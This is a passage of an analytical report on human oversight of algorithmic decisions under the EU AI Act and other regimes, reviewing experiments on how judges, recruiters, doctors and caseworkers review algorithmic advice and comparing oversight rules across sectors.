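Lawmakers want oversight to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues identify three ways oversight might make decisions fairer: correcting the system's bias, ensuring that someone is accountable, and bringing empathy to individual cases. They conclude that the Act only partly supports each of them.

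Correcting bias is the hardest part of oversight for a recruiter. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work by Langer and colleagues, the software's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women (30%) and four men (40%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but the recruiter may still think the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so the provider's threshold does not bind the recruiter, whether or not the software meets it.

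The numbers in this example are too small to show much, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. With a thousand applicants, the same ratio would deserve an investigation, but the recruiter would need a report on all the decisions to see it, however carefully they read individual files. Even with a good report, someone would have to choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

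The accountability argument is that software can't be liable for harm, so a person or company must answer for its decisions. The Act places duties on the provider and the deployer, which is better than leaving everything to the recruiter. But Corrêa and colleagues warn that, without explicit organisational duties, the burden may still fall on the appointed overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". A recruiter could become a moral crumple zone if the employer blames them for missing errors that its own schedule left no time to find.

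Showing empathy is a more realistic role for the recruiter. If the software counts a two-year gap in an applicant's work history against her, the recruiter can ask about it and learn that she was caring for her father. Corrêa and colleagues regret that the Act does not even require that overseers have enough time for this. They also warn that explaining the score can backfire, because people tend to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and do not examine the explanation itself.

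Corrêa and colleagues suggest that deployers could make overseers form their own view before consulting the output, but the chain can do this only if the provider's interface allows it. Their article does not discuss the risk that empathy could bring back the unequal treatment oversight was supposed to prevent, since a recruiter may sympathise more readily with applicants whose lives resemble their own. A better reason to involve the recruiter is that they can find out relevant facts the software lacks. For addressing discrimination across hundreds of decisions, regular statistical checks are more promising than a person at the end of the process.

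### The delay and the duty on AI literacy

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those with a purpose listed in Annex III, must comply from December 2, 2027. This includes the hiring tool.
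- High-risk systems embedded in products such as medical devices must comply from August 2, 2028.

The delay gives companies time to prepare for standards that are not yet final. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems in products will need oversight under the Act. For example, software that only makes a lift more efficient would probably fall outside the definition if its failure could not endanger anyone. The amendment also removed machinery from the products that must meet the full high-risk rules directly, and left the AI requirements for machinery to further legislation.

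The amendment weakened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The replacement, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Because these measures no longer have to aim at a sufficient level of literacy, a company can comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some employees learn little from it.

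This change will matter less for high-risk systems once Article 26 applies, because deployers will still have to choose overseers with the "necessary" competence and training. Until December 2027, the supermarket's recruiter can rely only on the softer duty under the Act, and Article 26 will never apply to lower-risk tools.

### Do the standard and guidelines require tests with real users?

A harmonised standard will largely determine how much a provider must do to show that people can oversee its system. Providers do not have to use such a standard, but if a system conforms to one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

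The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards covering every element of Article 14 by August 31, 2025. The standards must include methods for verification, validation and testing "where applicable", and criteria that someone can check objectively. The standards bodies had already reported significant delays in September 2024, and they missed the new deadline too.

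In February 2026, the plan was to cover oversight in the same standard as logging and transparency, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). Oversight now has a separate standard, prEN 18229-3, which is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, released it on August 7 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until October 7. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has offered companies non-final advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

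The draft's table of contents is encouraging in some respects. It has clauses on how quickly people must react, on overload and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It distinguishes reviewing past decisions, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously, which matches the evidence that these kinds of oversight go wrong in different ways. For biometric identification, it includes ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

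The draft also has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", which goes beyond awareness. It is unclear from the heading who would take part in the test. A provider might give recruiters a realistic set of applications containing errors, or have a specialist inspect the screens, but only the first would be an operator validation test. The clauses on awareness and testing fill less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed method. According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may do less about working conditions at the deployer.

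The Commission's guidelines do not require tests with users. They cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on how to comply will follow, as *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains. The guidelines were due in February 2026, came out as a draft in May and were open for comment until June 23. At that point it was unclear when the Commission would finish them, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

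The Act has the same gap. Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose, which a company could do without having a recruiter use the system. VDE notes that the system's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but that assessment can be a written argument rather than a test with users.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a system could pass even if its overseers miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and correct the outputs accurately. Such studies need people trained in psychology or a related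 field, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a study when the checklist results are unclear.

That combination gives too much weight to the checklist, which can produce clear results even when it measures the wrong thing. It would be better to divide the work according to the roles in the Act. The provider of a hiring tool may sell it to hundreds of employers, so it can spread the cost of one good study with representative recruiters. Each employer could then run a much smaller check with its own staff and usual workload, conditions the provider cannot reproduce.

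Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as evidence accumulates. The Commission's request appears more cautious, because it defines the state of the art as consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. The difference may be small for automation bias, since experiments had documented it by 1999 and standards writers do not need new research to justify testing for it.

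## Experiments on people reviewing algorithmic decisions

A reviewer can catch many of an algorithm's mistakes and still increase the total number of errors, because reviewers also reverse correct decisions. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong decisions, which corrects 20 and leaves 30. The reviewer also reverses 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 47.5 errors on average. The total rises from 50 errors to an average of 77.5.

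Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and m the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses by mistake. Review removes c × e errors per decision and adds m × (1 − e), so it lowers the number of errors only if

c / m > (1 − e) / e

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19 and this reviewer's ratio is 8. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors can wrongly reverse no more than about 2.1% of the good decisions and still break even. Review reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of all reversals are correct, and here only 20 out of 67.5 are.

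The required ratio rises as the algorithm improves, from 4 at an error rate of 20% to 99 at 1%. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by psychologists and a lawyer, gives a hypothetical example in which a diagnostic program is right 90% of the time and doctors are right 80% of the time. If the doctors replaced all the program's yes-or-no diagnoses with their own, and their mistakes were independent of the program's, they would correct 80 of its 100 errors in 1,000 cases but make 180 correct diagnoses wrong. Doctors who are less accurate than the program can improve its results only if they can tell when to overrule it.

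The calculation changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals of a disability benefit, and a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and the good the reviewer does now far outweighs the harm, because the 20 wrongful refusals the reviewer corrects count for 200 and the wrongful payments the reviewer causes count for 47.5. For decisions to grant the benefit, the required ratio rises to 190. An office with these priorities should have people review the refusals and leave most grants unreviewed.

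### Volunteers and risk scores

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people improve on a risk score. Green and Chen recruited 554 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again or miss a court date. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. Each answer's score was 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and what happened, so a perfect answer scored 1 and an answer of 50% always scored 0.75.

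| | Average accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. They could not tell how accurate the score had been on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own answers, the worse they did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a more discouraging experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If reviewers reverse good advice more readily than bad, they add more errors than they remove unless the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

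However, Green and Chen's task was very hard. About 30% of the released defendants in their data broke the terms of their release. If their sample was similar, someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the people who had the algorithm's help. The profiles contained little that could reveal which defendants would break the terms. The experiment is therefore good evidence about forecasts but weaker evidence about files in which a careful reader could find a mistake.

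The participants also introduced a racial disparity, although the algorithm did not use race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its upward influence on them was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was black. This was partly because they reacted to prior convictions, which were already included in the score and were more common among the black defendants.

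### Judges with aims of their own

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above and below the cut-off score. Those who narrowly qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

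One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. The scores raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for the young. Many of the judges' overrides for young defendants were mistakes as predictions of reoffending, but they may not have been mistakes as sentences, since judges have long treated youth as a reason for blaming someone less. Calculating a reviewer's error rates therefore requires first deciding what the decision is for.

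Bail has a narrower purpose, which makes overrides easier to judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial of another pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of the control group.

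### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Reviewers might also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to assess teachers and gave them a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted the other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though this does not show that they resisted bad advice. In a second study, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, regardless of its source.

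The third study repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and the selective pattern did not appear. The government had just been through a scandal over an algorithm that had helped it wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or hold in other countries.

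The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test of whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender, which stood for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained algorithms to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

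Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, and the rest had help from one of the algorithms. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the algorithm's grade, so a recruiter using the generic version could see minus signs next to "female". The instructions also warned that relying on this version could lead to discrimination.

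The professionals followed the generic algorithm as often as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Still, the algorithms changed which applicants they favoured. Without an algorithm, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

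The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion well, but nobody had given the professionals the job of preventing discrimination. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic algorithm was more accurate than the fair one (about 92% compared with 85%), so they had a financial reason to accept its bias. Many workplaces create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. An overseer whose task was to look for bias, and who could see figures for hundreds of decisions instead of 12 pairs, might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

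### What the child-welfare staff knew

The best evidence that review can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. The county later found that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs, often because a database query returned zeros where a family had a record.

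*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, so the extra investigations seem to have been well chosen.

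Staff were less successful when the fault made scores too high. The tool marked the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of marked cases and 57% of those marked only because of the fault, so they rejected false alarms somewhat more often but still accepted most of them.

After the tool arrived, the share of cases deserving the mandatory mark that were investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so the staff had not simply ignored it. But they had information that the faulty calculation lacked. They had listened to the call and could see the family's actual history in the county's records. They also had time to look, and had learned to read those records before any score existed.

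This kind of error was also relatively easy for a reviewer to catch. If the input showed zero earlier reports when there had been three, anyone with the file could find the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether staff corrected for wrong inputs, not whether they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a poor estimate of the danger to a child. Reviewers have much less to go on when the inputs are right but the algorithm weights them badly.

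### Doctors and language models

Doctors who use a language model often have the same facts as the model, because they type them in. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group.

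A different procedure produced a better result in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), in which Everett and colleagues had a doctor and a language model each diagnose a case independently. The model then listed their points of agreement and disagreement and commented on the differences. The 70 clinicians in the trial averaged 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the model's, and 85% when they saw the model's first. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either joint procedure. Having to address each disagreement may have helped doctors accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

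Neither trial shows what happens when the model gives plausible but wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The gap shows how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than with sound advice, not how they would have done without any, but it does show that the training did not protect these doctors from being misled.

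In clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, software reviewed the clinicians' work, checking their notes during the visit and warning them when something looked wrong. A 2025 study of almost 40,000 visits found that clinicians with this tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Because the person still does the task, this arrangement also avoids much of the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

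Newer models perform better than the ones used in these trials. When a model makes fewer mistakes, a reviewer has to be more accurate for overruling it to do more good than harm.

### The warnings in State v. Loomis

Courts and lawmakers often try to improve review by warning the reviewer. The best-known example comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis objected because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check how the program had weighed his record.

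The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using the scores but set limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that covers five points:

- The company has refused to disclose how the program weighs factors or calculates scores.
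- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- The developers designed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. It also pointed out that the corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the program in about 10% of cases. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge had mentioned the risk tools when ruling out probation, but later said the sentence would have been the same without them. The Supreme Court accepted this. Green and Chen's participants had a fair sense of how strongly the score had influenced them, but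 unlike a judge defending a sentence, they had no reason to play it down.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings about the limitations of machine advice in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in 50 past cases whose outcomes were known. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language made no real difference, nor did adding that the predictions were not very accurate.

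The researchers then tried stronger measures. Feedback combined with payment for correct answers had a small effect that was only weakly significant. Adding striking graphical warnings did make people follow the advice less, but mainly when the advice was closer to the truth, so the warnings lowered the quality of the overrides.

A general warning gives people a reason to distrust every score but no way to tell which scores are wrong. It can make them reverse more decisions, but most of the decisions they could reverse are right. A warning about the specific case would be more useful, such as a note that the program had no data on the defendant's last five years. A general notice about automation bias under the EU AI Act would have the same weakness.

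### Explanations

Explanations give reviewers information about the individual case, but they have not reliably helped them find errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw which characteristics had counted against each applicant, but followed the discriminatory algorithm as often as the fair one. Everyone with an algorithm saw such an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether they would have done worse without it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

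Presenting arguments for both possible answers has shown some promise. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually right. The arguments made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the system's answer even when it was incorrect. Time and access to independent information are therefore not enough for effective oversight if people use them to look for support for the system's answer.

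De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the lack of an explanation may have helped the hotline staff. If the tool had listed its inputs, staff might have trusted the list and not opened the records, though someone might also have spotted the zeros.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to record their own view before seeing the algorithm's advice is a popular proposal, and it reduces deference. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 online participants an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Procedures that made people think before accepting its advice, such as having them decide first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. These procedures helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

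Reducing deference to the AI does not always improve decisions, though. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their opinion before seeing the model's scored 3 points lower than those who saw the model's first, a difference that could be due to chance. The Loomis warnings did not change bail decisions, whether or not participants had decided first.

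Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's probably makes most sense where they are about as accurate as the software or have information it lacks. For example, a benefits officer who has read a consultant's letter should form a view before seeing the score. Where the software is much more accurate, deciding first mainly gives the reviewer a worse answer to defend. Whichever is more accurate, the office can use the recorded first answers to see how often reviewers change their minds to match the software, and whether the change was for the better.

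### Planted errors and accountability

Qazi and colleagues planted errors to measure how well doctors caught them. Planting errors in daily work might also make reviewers better at catching them, but the evidence on this comes mostly from people who search images. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people searching simulated luggage missed many more targets when targets were rare. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses in the period that followed.

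The bursts worked by making people readier to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport leads to a bag search, but in an office it may overturn a correct decision. An agency that plants errors should therefore count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse as well as the planted errors they catch. Reversals are few, so checking each one a second time would limit these mistakes.

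Accountability has also reduced errors in the laboratory. In a follow-up to their flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not help in the same way.

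Outside the laboratory, employers and voters rarely judge reviewers on accuracy alone. Virginia's judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who would not have. Virginia introduced a separate score to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders, yet sentences for this group fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for leniency. In Allegheny County, staff needed approval to close a flagged case but not to open one, which made it easier to agree with the software. Requiring reviewers to give reasons for a sample of confirmations as well as for overrides would remove that imbalance.

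### Volunteers and officials

Most of these interventions have been tested on volunteers. Unlike these volunteers, officials know the job, can often get more information, and make decisions with real consequences. They also have habits, targets and views about justice that a volunteer on a website does not bring to the task.

Few studies directly compare people with professional training to the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 1,592 members of the public did the same task, identifying aircraft with a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Algorithm aversion was almost identical in the two groups, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, so military education did not make people more willing to accept good advice. But cadets are still students,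 and the result might not hold for officers who identify aircraft for a living.

Studies of volunteers and professionals agree most on how people handle forecasts. Green and Chen's participants made a risk score less accurate, and so did most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. The algorithm's influence on people's decisions varies much more. *Man and machine* reports that in an earlier bail experiment, described in Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi's *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, volunteers changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Virginia's judges changed sentences by about a quarter at the cut-off. A laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to how far a particular office will follow its software.

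Laboratory studies are also likely to underestimate experts who have information of their own, because experimenters usually give the person and the algorithm the same facts. The hotline staff and the best bail judges did well when they knew something the algorithm didn't. The volunteers' poor results should therefore carry less weight when a file contains such information, though they are probably a fair guide to how a reviewer will do with only the score and the data behind it.

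The staff in the hotline study had learned to assess cases before the tool arrived, just as the operators of the first automated plants had once run the process by hand. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would resist a wrong score as often. Their data end in December 2017, which is too early to answer that question.

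## What the regimes share and where they differ

Reviewers seem to do best when they have information the software lacks, time to use it, and nothing to gain by simply agreeing. A law may or may not ensure these conditions. In the table, "guidance" means only a non-binding document covers the point, and "partly" means the rule covers some of it.

| Regime | States the person's purpose | Regulates the interface | Time and workload | Skill | Operator validation test | Performance data | If the person fails |
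|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Personal licence | Guidance | Guidance | Automatic protection |
| US trains | Partly | Yes | Partly | Certificate | No | Partly | Automatic braking |
| Airliners | Partly | Yes | Partly | Licence | Partly | Partly | Second pilot |
| Level 2 cars (UN) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Driving licence | No | Partly | Car stops |
| Level 3 cars (UN) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Driving licence | No | Partly | Car stops |
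| GDPR, Article 22 | Partly | No | No | Guidance | No | No | Rights only if the review was a token |
| California | No | No | No | Must understand the output | No | No | Nothing |
| Canada | No | No | No | Training | No | Partly | Existing appeals |
| Colorado | Partly | Partly | No | Training | No | No | Review on request |
| US federal agencies | No | No | No | Training and assessment | No | Partly | Remedy or appeal |
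| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | Competence and training | Draft standard | Partly | Other safeguards on the system |

Every row includes a skill requirement, probably because a duty to train people is easy to write and requires few other changes. For car drivers, the requirement is an ordinary licence, and the driving test was designed for people who do the driving themselves.

The regimes in the table differ most on time and workload. The rules for reactors and vehicles all deal with both in some way, while none of the six regimes for decisions about people limits how many cases a reviewer handles. Interface rules divide the regimes in nearly the same way. Regulators of aircraft and trains write rules for designers and manufacturers, whereas data protection law and the North American rules mostly address the organisation that uses the software, which may have bought the interface ready-made.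 The AI Act is an exception because its drafters modelled it on product safety law, so it also addresses the manufacturer.

What happens when the human overseer fails depends partly on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a train or a car usually makes it safer, so a machine can do that when the operator isn't paying attention. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so it relies on a second pilot. A benefits claim has no obviously safe state either, since halting the software leaves the claimant without money. Most regimes for automated decisions therefore rely on the wronged person to complain, and California's rules give that person no grounds for complaint under them if the reviewer was qualified.

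No regime in the table has a general legal requirement to test the finished system on representative users. The nuclear regulator asks for such a test in guidance, and Congress requires a range of airline pilots to take part only when the FAA evaluates training. American law does require this test for some medical devices.

### Medical devices tested on their users

Crootof and colleagues give medical devices as their third example of US regulation that draws on human factors research, after trains and reactors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the makers of certain moderate-risk devices, such as machines that perform chest compressions, to show through human factors testing that the intended users can use the design and its labelling effectively.

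The three regulators differ in how much design detail they set out and whether they put it in law. The railroad regulator writes detailed design rules into law, down to the number of colours on a screen. The nuclear regulator puts a general duty in law and the detail in guidance. The FDA gives even more general guidance, asking for an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use", but it pays more attention than the other two to where people will use the device. A room may be too dark to read the display or too noisy to hear an alarm, the device may be in a moving vehicle, or someone may pick up the wrong model when several lie side by side.

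Crootof and colleagues presume that the FDA does this because users and settings vary more for medical devices than for trains or reactors. They vary at least as much for hiring software, so the FDA's approach is a better model for it than the approach used for reactor control rooms. But the FDA's test checks whether people can use a device, and a recruiter can use a scoring tool exactly as intended and still accept a bad score. A test of oversight would therefore have to include wrong outputs.

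### Why adding a person can make things worse

Policymakers understandably fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" of expecting a flexible person and a rigid algorithm to combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can happen, but the combination can equally have the weaknesses of both. A slow person can hold up a fast program, a biased person can undo its consistency, and the program's pace can leave the person no time to consider the individual case. Automation also changes the person's job, so the new job may not need the skills that justified adding a person.

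Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud charge, and took money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Reviewers probably helped, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but it had better reason to stop using MIDAS, because nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

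Distrust of automation can be dangerous too. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had learned not to trust the ship's faulty navigation system, so he ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realizing it. The notice showing which station had control was too small to catch their attention. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

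Jones has a more cheerful example. In a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs beat a supercomputer and several teams of grandmasters. They were weaker players, but handled their computers better. Jones takes this as a sign that the way people and machines work together can matter more than the strength of either, and proposes seven principles for automation:

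1. assess the risks
2. make the process transparent
3. detect and correct errors
4. take care in sensitive situations
5. test for discrimination
6. compare people and machines before moving a task from one to the other
7. list what is predictable and what is not.

These headings are sensible, but an agency could claim to follow all seven without measuring anything. The sixth is the most useful because it requires a comparison.

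Engineers have made a similar case to lawyers. Canellas, Haga and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Human-Automation Regulation*, offered regulators an approach from cognitive engineering, which designs work around how people think and act with machines. They intended it for everything from one driver in an automated car to a worldwide network of airliners. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, called the levels of automation used by the US car safety regulator a liability for design and regulation. There is good reason to distrust such levels as a basis for law, because a level assigns the driver a duty, such as watching the road, without providing evidence that drivers can perform it.

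### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues think policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. They list nine roles, several of which one person may fill at once:

- **Correction:** fixing the algorithm's mistakes, countering its bias or fitting its result to an unusual case. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor may know that the patient refuses them.
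- **Resilience:** taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down.
- **Justification:** giving reasons that the affected person can accept or dispute.
- **Dignity:** ensuring that someone treats the affected person as a person.
- **Accountability:** being answerable for the result.
- **Standing in:** showing that the authorities have done something about automation, whether or not it helps.
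- **Friction:** slowing a process that would otherwise go too fast.
- **Keeping a job:** the "warm body" role, which protects the worker.
- **Interface:** explaining the system to the people it affects, or entering their information.

Each role needs different powers. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the decision. One who justifies decisions must understand them but does not need the power to change them. One who takes the blame only has to be present. A law that requires "human oversight" without specifying the role lets an organisation choose the least demanding role and describe it as the most demanding one.

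When legislators don't state what role the human should play, they can also miss alternatives. For example, a profession may defend its jobs by arguing that its members catch errors. If errors are the real concern, a more accurate algorithm might do more good, but legislators can't weigh that option until the argument about jobs is made openly.

Once the role is clear, Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the technology, the people and the organisation around them as one system. They criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the system and its overseer together and did not require the organisation using the software to train anyone. The final Act addresses the second criticism by adding duties on competence, training and authority. The first still applies, because the provider designs the oversight and the deployer staffs it.

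### Proof before use

Ben Green, who ran the experiment on volunteers and risk scores with Yiling Chen, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that current policies let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm their algorithms do, and he would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

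This rightly places the burden of proof on the government. Under most of the regimes in the table, a government can assume that human review is effective until someone shows otherwise, and it seldom collects the evidence needed to show that.

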